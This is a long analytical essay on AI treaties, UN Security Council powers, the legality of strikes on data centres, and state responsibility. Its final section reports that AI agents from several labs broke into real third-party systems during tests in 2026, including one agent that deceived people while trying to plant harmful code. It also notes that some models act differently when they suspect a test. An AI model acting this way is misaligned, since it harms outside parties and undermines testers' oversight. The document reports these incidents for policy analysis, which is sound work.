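The company in Texas was easy to police because everyone knew where its chips were. Article V is meant to make the location of AI chips known everywhere. Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each party must register every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move it into a declared facility. The party must update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Ownership does not change. Large data centres can stay where they are, but owners of smaller clusters may have to send their chips to a shared site and use them remotely.

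New chips are easier to track than old ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print them. Under Article VI, inspectors would follow each AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Sales to states outside the treaty would face a presumption of denial, which would give those states a reason to join. Taiwan's status is a difficulty, since China regards it as a province. Scher and colleagues suggest an arrangement similar to the one Taiwan has for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but considers itself bound by its principles, and it accepts inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

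The main difficulty is finding hidden clusters. The drafters think that intelligence agencies can easily find a site with 100,000 chips and can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 chips, and they expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. Clusters that might escape detection could still reach the prohibited level. By the arithmetic of the Texas example, 1,000 H100s would take 12 days and 100 would take about four months.

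The low cap provides some margin against cheating. In the drafters' view, a model trained with just over 10^24 FLOP in 2025 was not dangerous, and a secret project that wanted a hundred times as much compute would need more than three years on 1,000 chips. The margin shrinks if a cheater can link many small sites over the internet, a possibility that MIRI examined in April 2026. To help expose violations, the treaty would also void any non-disclosure agreement that stops employees from reporting them, and oblige parties to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

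Article VII also makes an exception for government sites. At facilities that matter for national security, the agency can use lighter methods and give foreign inspectors less access. No military would accept the treaty without something like this, but a state that wanted to cheat would presumably cheat there, perhaps with a private developer's staff and models.

### Why the draft also limits research

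A fixed compute threshold allows more capable models as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could match today's prohibited 10^24 FLOP training run with only 10^22 FLOP, which the draft does not require anyone to report. A December 2025 MIRI analysis suggests the factor might be 60 a year for developers catching up with existing models, in which case the same hundredfold drop would take under 14 months.

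The draft's first answer is to lower the threshold. The head of the agency can do this immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. This works for a while. But if the reporting threshold fell a hundredfold, to 10^20 FLOP, a cluster of 16 H100s would cross it in less than two hours, and the treaty would regulate universities and small firms. Eventually it would have to regulate home computers, which the drafters doubt is possible and think would be wrong anyway.

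Their second answer, in Article VIII, is to restrict research that makes training more efficient. The ban would also cover research on better AI chips and on methods of training across scattered sites. Parties could not fund, teach or publish prohibited work. Each would need a domestic agency with the power to punish researchers. The United States and China could interview scientists and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies together employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. A government could keep track of that many people, but tens of millions may know the basics.

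This is probably the article most exposed to a constitutional challenge in the United States. The closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even someone who has never worked for the government. The Supreme Court has never decided whether this is compatible with free speech. In 1979 the government sued the magazine *The Progressive* to stop an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case. Scher and colleagues also cite the export rules that once treated encryption software as a munition. That precedent is not very encouraging, because strong encryption spread anyway, and in 1996 a federal court in California held that source code was protected speech.

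So the compute cap depends on the research ban, which is harder to enforce. The draft also relies on its drafters' judgement in August 2025 that existing models could not do much to advance AI research. They warned that if this changed, a treaty would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. AI systems have since taken on a substantial part of the research at leading companies, so a treaty signed now would need more intrusive monitoring than MIRI's draft.

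### What inspectors have managed before

The nuclear and chemical treaties are the best evidence that inspection can work at this scale. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, using over 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and some 23,000 seals that reveal tampering with material or equipment. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states have declared 97 production facilities and verifiably destroyed most of them.

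The chemical treaty is an especially useful example of how a treaty can reach companies. After the United States ratified it in 1997, Congress passed an implementing act, the Commerce Department wrote regulations, and international inspectors gained access to privately owned American chemical plants. The draft AI treaty would need the same steps. US domestic law also offers models. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, and an American slaughterhouse cannot operate unless a federal inspector is on site.

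Both treaties have worked better for declared sites than for hidden ones. Iraq was a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and accepted regular inspections in the 1980s while it ran a secret weapons programme nearby, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA later obtained wider powers through an additional protocol that each state may choose to accept. In 1993 the agency relied partly on intelligence from member states to request a special inspection in North Korea, which refused. Syria joined the chemical convention in 2013 and gave up a declared stockpile. Investigators later concluded that its forces had kept using chemical weapons, and in 2021 the other parties suspended its voting rights.

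Article X of the AI draft borrows the challenge inspection, the chemical convention's tool for investigating suspected hidden sites. Any party can request one. Under the chemical convention, the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it within 12 hours. Under MIRI's draft, it needs the consensus of the council, including the suspected country if that is the United States or China. Once the council agrees, the host must grant access within 24 hours, but no country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. Even the stronger chemical version has had little practical effect, because no state had requested a challenge inspection by 2025. Governments seem to fear retaliation, or the embarrassment of finding nothing.

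The nuclear analogy fails in two important ways. Uranium is heavy and radioactive, and enriching it takes large plants and a lot of time, whereas someone can copy a trained model in minutes and the copy emits nothing. The world has also survived some failures to stop the spread of nuclear weapons so far. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed outside the NPT and built them, and North Korea left the treaty and built them too. If MIRI is right about superintelligence, a single failure would be fatal, so a treaty with the NPT's record would not be good enough.

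The NPT also let the five leading nuclear powers keep their weapons while other members agreed not to acquire any, whereas the AI draft would have the two leaders stop first. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is a better precedent for that. Under it, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missile and let each other's inspectors monitor the gates of former missile factories for 13 years. The treaty worked for a long time, but it ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a forbidden missile.

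### Punishing violators, and letting states leave

If the council finds a violation, Article XI allows it to demand extra monitoring, require the violator to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions" under Article XII. These could include disabling data centres. (Whether a state could lawfully use force to do so depends on the UN Charter, which the next section covers.)

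The annotated draft awkwardly links registering chips to making them easier to attack. In its 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed to keep its operational centrifuges, the machines that can enrich uranium, at only two sites, Natanz and Fordow. Israel and the United States struck both in June 2025. The drafters cite this as evidence that concentrating equipment makes it easier to destroy in a crisis. They are right, and this vulnerability is part of how the treaty would deter cheating. But a government deciding whether to move its chips into a few declared buildings will also know that doing so makes them easier to destroy.

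A state might also withdraw. The NPT lets a party leave with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests". North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. An AI project could move much faster. A country with 100,000 H100s in monitored buildings could finish a 10^24 FLOP training run within three hours of expelling the inspectors, and one a hundred times larger in 12 days.

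Drafters could leave out the right to withdraw. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally cannot lawfully leave a treaty that has no exit clause, unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. Omitting the clause would make withdrawal unlawful but would not prevent it, and would probably deter some states from joining. Long notice periods have a similar weakness, as they restrain only governments that care about complying.

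MIRI's draft relies more on making a sudden exit less useful. The council can cap the number of AI chips that factories produce each year, so that no country builds up a large surplus. Before anyone transfers chip-making machines, even to another party to the treaty, the council must consider the risk that the recipient will withdraw and approve the transfer unanimously. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter treaty would destroy existing chips and dismantle the factories, after which a defector might need a decade to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips because people get so much value from the models that run on them. That is probably the right choice politically, but it means the treaty depends on other states reacting to a defection within days.

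### Agents built to obey a treaty

Some of these problems would be smaller if AI systems refused to break the treaty. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article published by the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that states build agents that carry out instructions unless doing so would violate a designated treaty. The treaty text would be a fixed reference for the agent, similar to the written constitutions on which some developers already train models. If an official told such an agent to buy 2,000 chips for an undeclared site, it would look up the duty to register clusters and decline.

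The attraction is less intrusive monitoring. Arms control inspectors have always had to choose between seeing too little to be sure and seeing so much that they learn military secrets. If a state could prove its agents will not break the rules, its rivals would not need to watch everything the agents do. The article also suggests that such agents might be harder to use for exploiting loopholes. The agents could interpret the treaty using the ordinary rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, or a special tribunal could settle disputed points. The article's preferred view is that international law should treat the agents' actions as those of the state that deploys them.

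The proposal would help only a little with a ban on training, though. It covers agents that states deploy but leaves out those of private companies, which do most of the training. Verification would also remain difficult, because inspectors would have to confirm that a government is running the treaty-following agent and has no hidden agent it could use to cheat. The proposal would help more if every capable agent had the same restriction and large AI projects depended so heavily on agents that nobody could run a secret project without them, but neither condition holds today.

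The idea of an AI that obeys a treaty is also in tension with one of MIRI's main reasons for wanting a ban. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably give an AI a particular goal or set of preferences. If so, nobody can reliably make it obey a treaty either, especially when it is smarter than the people checking. If developers did learn to build agents that follow a legal text under pressure, this argument for the ban would weaken.

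### Pausing only when the risk is too high

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield et al., 2025) reviews earlier proposals and recommends a milder, conditional treaty. Like the draft treaty, it has a compute threshold, but crossing it would trigger oversight rather than a prohibition. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's information security and corporate governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable.

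The two treaties differ mainly in the burden of proof. Under MIRI's draft, nobody may train above the cap until there is good evidence that doing so is safe, which could take decades. Under the conditional treaty, a developer may proceed unless the institutes find that doing so is dangerous. In the Texas example, a company that wanted to continue past 10^24 FLOP could ask the auditors for permission. This gives the company a reason to cooperate with them, and lets governments sign the treaty without first accepting that superintelligence would kill everyone.

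MIRI would object that the auditors cannot do their job. Testing is much better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it is safe, and some models now behave differently when they suspect a test. A pause may also come too late, since the dangerous system might already exist by the time the auditors object. Scholefield's approach could partly address these problems by auditing during training and setting the threshold well below the danger level. But "unacceptable" has no agreed meaning, and any finding would follow months of pressure from a company with billions of dollars at stake.

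The institutes are also poorly suited to hold this much power. Governments mostly set them up to test models and give advice, not to issue orders, and each would sometimes have to rule against its own country's leading company. The conditional treaty would therefore need national statutes at least as much as MIRI's treaty would. It still seems more likely than MIRI's to attract signatures. It would also be a reasonable second choice for someone who shares MIRI's fears, if a later decision could turn the pause into a lasting ban.

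### The US Senate

The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to consent to a treaty, which means 67 votes if all 100 attend. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 by 74 votes to 26, with 28 conditions. The chemical industry supported that treaty, which banned weapons that the United States had already decided to destroy. Two years later the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48, partly because some senators doubted that anyone could verify compliance. An AI ban would be harder to verify than either treaty and would cost American companies far more.

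Senators could also consent to the treaty but undermine its inspections. The law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. If Congress set the same condition for an AI treaty, Chinese inspectors could lose access to the sites that concerned China most, and China would surely claim the same right.

Congress can instead approve an agreement by ordinary legislation, as it did in 1972 for an interim limit on strategic missiles, although in practice this now usually takes 60 votes in the Senate. A president can also make a political commitment alone, as Barack Obama did in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which Donald Trump abandoned in 2018. Legislation has an advantage for an AI treaty, because Congress would have to pass a statute anyway before the ban could bind any company. The same bill could approve the agreement,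 forbid the training runs and fund the inspectors. It might also have to provide compensation under the Fifth Amendment if private owners lost the use of their chips.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed to

Neither the United States nor China has endorsed a ban. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", as the newsletter AI Safety in China reported. The administration has since become more willing to talk, at least to China, and in May 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to restart official talks on AI. According to the same newsletter, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, described the aim as keeping powerful models away from "non-state actors". The two countries could share that goal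 without slowing their own AI development.

In September 2026, when Xi visited Washington, the US and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls AI "Super Intelligence". That is just Trump's preferred name for AI, so the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" does not imply that Washington accepts MIRI's concerns. At the same meeting, Trump showed little appetite for further guardrails, since he did not want to put America's lead at risk, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

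Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides also expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that none of this includes a commitment to slow AI development. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that after Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That agreement covers how AI is used and does not restrict what companies may train.

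China's public statements are more favourable to international rules. In July 2026 Xi called for "a consensus-based global governance framework" and for measures "to forestall loss of control". In September a Chinese standards body warned that AI was showing signs of recursive self-improvement, and that its development might exceed human control. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects these and many similar statements. MIRI wants a treaty and chose the quotations accordingly, but even in its selection no Chinese official proposes to stop training larger models. A government also risks little by calling for global governance if it expects the United States to refuse.

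Judging by their stated preferences, China and the United States would favour different versions of the draft. China wants the UN at the centre, which fits the 15-member council better than the bilateral one. The United States objects to international bodies with central control, so it would presumably object less to the bilateral council. Each government could also think that it was the loser. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty gives up America's technological lead. Chinese officials might reply that it would freeze their companies in second place, since everyone could keep using the models they already have.

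The United States and China might join anyway if they accept Martin and Kelly's argument that mutual restraint is rational for both. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months, so neither country gains much by stopping first. Scher and colleagues propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding restrictions in stages. The new dialogue and the incident channel would fit the first stage, although the governments have not presented them as steps towards stricter measures.

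Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested in September 2026 that a deal between the American and Chinese leaders could be "like a one-page document". But *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) reports that the two sides had not held even one official round of AI talks since 2024, and that AI had been squeezed into trade negotiations. MIRI's report runs to more than fifty pages because a single page could state a shared aim but could not set up the registers, inspections and approvals that would let either side believe the other.

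Even with enough trust, both governments would lack the staff for inspections. In June 2026, the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argued that neither yet has an institution that combines the technical capacity to evaluate models with authority over national security. Each would have to create one before it could send inspectors into the other's data centres.

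## The UN Security Council: orders to every state, sanctions and force

Unlike a treaty, a UN Security Council decision can bind all 193 UN members, including those that opposed it or had no seat on the Council. Five of the Council's 15 members (the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom) are permanent, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. A substantive decision needs nine votes and no veto from a permanent member.

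### Four articles of the UN Charter

In Article 25 of the UN Charter, the 1945 treaty that founded the organisation, members "agree to accept and carry out" the Council's decisions. States give this consent once, when they join. Under Article 103, their Charter duties override their other treaties, so a government could not refuse a Council order on AI chips because of a trade agreement. But much of what the Council adopts is only advice. The International Court of Justice held in 1971 that whether a resolution is binding depends on its wording and context. As a rule of thumb, a paragraph that begins "decides" is binding and one that begins "urges" is not.

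Before the Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, it must determine under Article 39 that there is a "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression". The Charter does not define a threat, and the Council has applied the word to white-minority rule in Southern Rhodesia (1966), international terrorism in general (2001) and the Ebola outbreak in West Africa (2014). No court has a standing power to review these findings. The Council could probably treat dangerous AI development as a threat if nine members voted to do so and no permanent member vetoed it, so the main obstacle is political.

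Article 41 covers measures short of force, such as cutting trade, transport or communications. The Council has come closest to ordering a halt to a technology programme in its dealings with Iran. In July 2006 it demanded that Iran suspend all uranium enrichment, including research and development. Iran refused, and in December the Council ordered every state to stop supplying the programme and to freeze the assets of listed people and companies. Iran continued enriching despite these sanctions. A similar listing could cut an AI developer off from its foreign bank accounts, chip suppliers and customers, but each government would have to impose the freeze under its own law, and courts can overturn it. In 2008 the EU's highest court struck down the European freeze on Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on a Council terrorism list, because he had had no chance to answer the evidence.

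Article 42 lets the Council use armed force if it considers that measures short of force "would be inadequate or have proved to be inadequate". The Charter's drafters expected governments to place troops at the Council's disposal, but none did, so the Council instead authorises willing states to act. In 1990, for example, it approved "all necessary means" to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. It could authorise the destruction of a data centre in the same way, but it could not oblige any state to carry it out.

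### Resolution 1540

Most binding resolutions deal with a particular country or conflict. Resolution 1540, which the Council adopted unanimously in April 2004, instead gives every state a permanent duty to legislate against private actors. This makes it the obvious precedent for AI.

Resolution 1540 followed the exposure of a smuggling network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani nuclear scientist, that sold enrichment technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. A Malaysian company had made centrifuge parts for the network. The company said it had not known what the parts were for, and the Malaysian police cleared it. Malaysia had no comprehensive law on exports of this kind, and the non-proliferation treaties barely addressed private suppliers.

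The resolution forbids states to help non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also orders them to "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" against non-state actors who make, acquire or use such weapons, or who assist or finance those who do. States must also account for and guard related materials, police their borders and control exports, with penalties for violations. Each state had six months to report to a Council committee. A resolution of this kind takes effect without ratification, but states still need national statutes and regulators to apply it to companies.

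Governments were slow to respond. By April 2006, two years after the vote, 129 states had reported and 62 had not. By 2022, fewer than ten had still not reported. Pakistan passed an export control act within months, India passed a statute on weapons of mass destruction in 2005, and Malaysia passed its Strategic Trade Act in 2010. So the resolution produced laws, including in the countries where the Khan network had operated.

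There is much less evidence on whether governments enforce those laws. The committee compiles its records from state submissions and public sources, and has no power to inspect. Its reviews found larger gaps in controls on biological materials and proliferation financing than in nuclear and chemical controls. Many poorer states lack the officials to run an export control system, and the Council has never punished a state for failing to carry out the resolution. A similar record would matter less for a rule on training than for a rule against stealing model weights, because a thief could take the weights to whichever country had the weakest law.

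### May the Council legislate?

Some governments and scholars thought the Council had exceeded its powers. In the debate before the vote, India objected to the Council legislating. Pakistan, then an elected member, voted in favour but argued that a body of 15 states should not make law for the rest.

The legal scholar Matthew Happold argued in 2003 that the Charter lets the Council respond to particular situations but does not empower it to make general rules for an indefinite future. He was writing about Resolution 1373, which ordered all states to criminalise the financing of terrorism after the attacks of September 2001. Stefan Talmon replied in *The Security Council as World Legislature* (2005) that a threat to the peace can be abstract, and that Article 41 does not confine the Council to orders about a single crisis. He accepted limits, including that the measures must be proportionate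 to the threat.

Practice has mostly supported Talmon. Nearly all states have reported under Resolution 1540, which they would be unlikely to do if they thought it void, and the Council has extended the mandate of the resolution's committee until 2032. But Resolution 1540 built on treaties against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons that most states had already joined. A Council resolution on AI would set the basic rule before states had agreed on one elsewhere. Happold's objection would be more persuasive in that case, especially to governments that expect AI to make them richer.

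### What a resolution on AI would say

A resolution modelled on 1540 might have four operative parts.

1. The Council determines that developing advanced AI without adequate safeguards is a threat to international peace and security.
2. Every state must pass and enforce laws that forbid anyone under its jurisdiction to train a model above a set amount of training compute without a licence.
3. Every state must make developers protect their model weights, keep a register of large chip clusters and control the export of both.
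4. Every state must report within six months to a committee, whose technical experts advise the Council on revising the threshold.

Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as one "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". This definition covers smugglers and terrorists, but arguably not a developer with a government licence. If the second part of the AI resolution used the same definition, a state could exempt its companies by licensing all of them. To prevent this, the Council would have to set minimum conditions for a licence, such as independent testing, and states have not yet agreed on any.

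An AI resolution would also differ in whom it restrains. No government openly defends a terrorist's right to make nerve gas, but an AI resolution would restrain some of the most valuable companies in the world, which their governments regard as national assets.

### The meetings of September 2026

The Council first met on AI in July 2023. China warned at that meeting that the technology should not become a "runaway horse", according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. The meeting on 23 September 2026 was narrower. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France called the meeting during the General Assembly's annual gathering of leaders, two months after OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and broken into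 the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Four people from outside government briefed the Council. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives the fullest list of their proposals. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast incident reporting, and secure channels for sharing information about vulnerabilities. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also asked for ways to verify states' commitments and a system for notifying governments of serious incidents. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face proposed requiring companies to share full records of their agents' actions.

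The fourth speaker, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI. He called for a shared definition of AI incidents and for international agreements on making AI safe by design. Stanciuc reports that he also called for licensing and said AI companies can slow down, rejecting their claim that competition leaves them no choice.

Most of these ideas concern standards and information, and states could adopt them without a Council order. Altman went further in one remark, saying that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align, monitor and control them. As a law, that would be a licensing rule with the burden of proof on the developer. But he offered it as a principle for companies and did not say who would judge the evidence.

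Of the proposals, Amodei's ban on AI-made biological weapons best fits the Council's existing law. Resolution 1540 already requires states to outlaw the making of biological weapons by non-state actors, and any assistance to them, whatever tools they use. It does not clearly require a developer to stop its model from giving such help unintentionally. A short new resolution could add that duty, and France's reasoning at the meeting would support it. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports France's argument that AI puts dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise within easier reach, which would bring it within the Council's remit. This is close to an Article 39 argument, although it covers misuse better than loss of control.

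The permanent members disagreed about what should follow. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese-language Xinhua report (尚 and 谭, 2026), summarises all five statements. France's foreign minister urged states to write rules together within the UN. Britain wanted governments to ensure that AI is safe and its makers transparent, and China called for cooperation that balanced development with security. Russia said that each state should decide on controls for itself. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause. The Center on International Cooperation quotes his warning that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

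Nothing binding followed. The summit between Trump and Xi that week produced the incident channel but no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). On 24 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, was still asking the Council to work towards a framework with independent oversight. He said that companies must be held accountable too, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

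Some campaigners had already turned to national governments. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, responded to the UN meetings with demands for "every country". The demands in Aguirre (2026), *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, include licensing before development and before release, criminal liability for executives, and shutting non-compliant companies out of national markets. A government can do all of this without the Council, but only one with a large market has much leverage over a foreign developer.

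### The veto

The United States and China can each block any binding resolution, and most leading AI developers are based in one of the two countries. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on recommending a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions or force. Either country could therefore veto sanctions against its own companies. No state has a veto in the General Assembly, but on such matters the Assembly can only make recommendations.

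The veto also shapes the resolutions that pass. During the talks on Resolution 1540, China had a reference to intercepting suspect ships removed. But the Council can act quickly when the permanent members agree. President George W. Bush asked for a new resolution on proliferation in September 2003, and the Council adopted Resolution 1540 seven months later, far faster than most treaties are agreed.

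The most likely AI resolution is therefore one that suits both Washington and Beijing. Bessent's stated aim in the US-China talks is to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, which is close to that of Resolution 1540 for weapons of mass destruction. Both governments could vote for duties to guard model weights and to punish terrorists who misuse AI. Such a resolution would be worth having and would give the leading developers real security obligations. But it would leave them free to train whatever their own governments allowed, and every other state would take on duties it had not negotiated.

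### Bombing a data centre

Some proposals for controlling AI rely on force as a last resort. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, wrote in *Time* in March 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence in which states would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance, first with cyberattacks and then, if those failed, with strikes on data centres.

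Article 2(4) of the Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against one another. The ban on threats matters for deterrence, because the International Court of Justice said in 1996 that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be unlawful. A state may use force with the Council's authorisation, with the consent of the country concerned, or in self-defence.

Consent would provide only a limited legal basis for enforcing MIRI's draft treaty, which includes disabling data centres as a possible enforcement measure. A party could agree in advance to let others do this on its territory, but lawyers dispute whether that consent would still be valid if its government objected at the time. A state outside the treaty would not have given consent.

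The remaining legal basis for force is self-defence, which Article 51 preserves "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments and lawyers accept that a state may also act just before an attack. They usually cite the *Caroline*, a steamer that British forces burned in American waters in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. The US secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later insisted that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". Any force must also be necessary and proportionate.

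Israel tested these limits in June 1981, when it bombed Osirak, an Iraqi reactor near Baghdad. Israel argued that Iraq meant to build nuclear weapons, and that the strike had to come before the reactor started up because bombing it later would spread radiation. The Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter. Governments have been less united since. The Council did not condemn Israel's destruction of a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007 or the strikes on Iran in June 2025, although many international lawyers considered the strikes on Iran unlawful.

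A lawyer defending a strike on an AI project would probably start with the purpose of the imminence rule, which is to make states wait while waiting is still safe. Some scholars therefore ask whether a state has reached its last chance to defend itself, even if the attack is far off. With AI, that last chance might come before training ends, because bombing a data centre would achieve little once the developer had copies of the finished model elsewhere. If MIRI is right about superintelligence, a rule requiring states to wait for the attack would protect nobody.

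The evidence is weakest at the last moment when force would still work. A government would have to act on a guess about what the model would be able to do, and experts disagree about whether superintelligence would be fatal. There may also be no armed attack to justify self-defence, because an armed attack normally means serious violence that someone directs at a state, and a company that loses control of its model intends no violence. Possessing a dangerous capability is not an attack either. If it were, India and Pakistan would have had a standing right to bomb each other's nuclear plants.

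Reciprocity may be the most serious problem. If fear of a rival's training run justified a strike, China could lawfully bomb a data centre in Texas, and the United States could bomb one in Inner Mongolia. Both have nuclear weapons, and each could sincerely believe the other was about to build something catastrophic. A government might instead plead necessity, a general defence for states facing "grave and imminent peril". But that defence cannot excuse aggression, which international law forbids without exception.

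Under present law, a strike meant only to stop a training run would almost certainly be illegal without the Council's approval. The case would be different if agents running in a foreign data centre were already shutting down another country's hospitals and power grid, people were dying, and the host government could not or would not switch the agents off. Many lawyers would treat cyber operations with such effects as an armed attack. The United States and several of its allies also hold that a state may defend itself on the territory of a government that is "unwilling or unable" to stop a private attacker, though other states reject this. Even then, the victim state would have to show that cutting the site's power or network connection would not be enough, and that destroying the building would stop the agents.

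## AI agents that broke into outside systems: when is a state responsible?

In 2026, AI agents from several developers broke into real computer systems belonging to third parties. None of the known cases came close to an armed attack, so the law of self-defence is of little use to the victims' governments. The relevant law is state responsibility, the rules that determine when a state has broken international law and what it must do as a result.

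After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had entered Hugging Face's systems, Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. The models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but an error in an environment built by Irregular, an evaluation company, had left them connected. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January, that its first search had missed.

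Other developers had similar accidents. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes that breach to an error by Meta's testing partner. Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, also during a test run by Irregular, and stopped after identifying the companies as real.

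The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, also had an incident in July, during tests in which it had deliberately given agents internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and deceived real people in the attempt. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

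### A private developer's agent

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed its articles on state responsibility in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat most of them as customary law. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act if an action or failure to act is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The conduct of a person or body is attributable to a state when the law treats it as the state's own.

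Suppose a developer in California tests an agent, and the agent enters the network of a manufacturer in Germany. (Germany is only an example; Anthropic has not said which countries its victims are in.) The manufacturer could try suing the developer. Hugging Face's chief executive said his company would not take legal action for now. Unauthorised access to a computer is an offence in the United States, as eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* points out, but it is less clear how the law treats an intrusion that no employee intended. Germany could hold the United States responsible for the intrusion itself only if one of the articles on attribution applied.

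Article 5 covers companies when they exercise governmental authority that a state's law gives them, as a private firm does when it runs a prison. A developer testing its own product has no such authority, even if the government regulates it closely or buys a lot from it. Article 5 could apply if a statute let a developer run cyber operations for an intelligence agency and, during one, its AI agent broke into a system it wasn't meant to enter.

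Article 8 covers private parties who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. In the leading case, *Nicaragua* (1986), the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels and helped choose their targets. The International Court of Justice held that this did not make the rebels' abuses attributable to the United States, because it had not had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. In 1999 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test of "overall control", which the International Court rejected for this purpose in 2007. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) argues that an AI system's autonomy does not affect attribution, because the law does not distinguish between acts performed by humans and by machines.

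Under this standard, subsidising a developer's data centre or asking for early access to its model would not make the United States responsible. Germany would need evidence that officials ordered the test or controlled it as it ran. If officials had ordered a test against a simulated target and the agent had attacked a real one, the commission's commentary suggests asking whether the unauthorised conduct was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. Anthropic found no sign that its models had pursued any goal beyond the exercises they had been given, so a court might well treat the intrusion as incidental, which could make the United States responsible.

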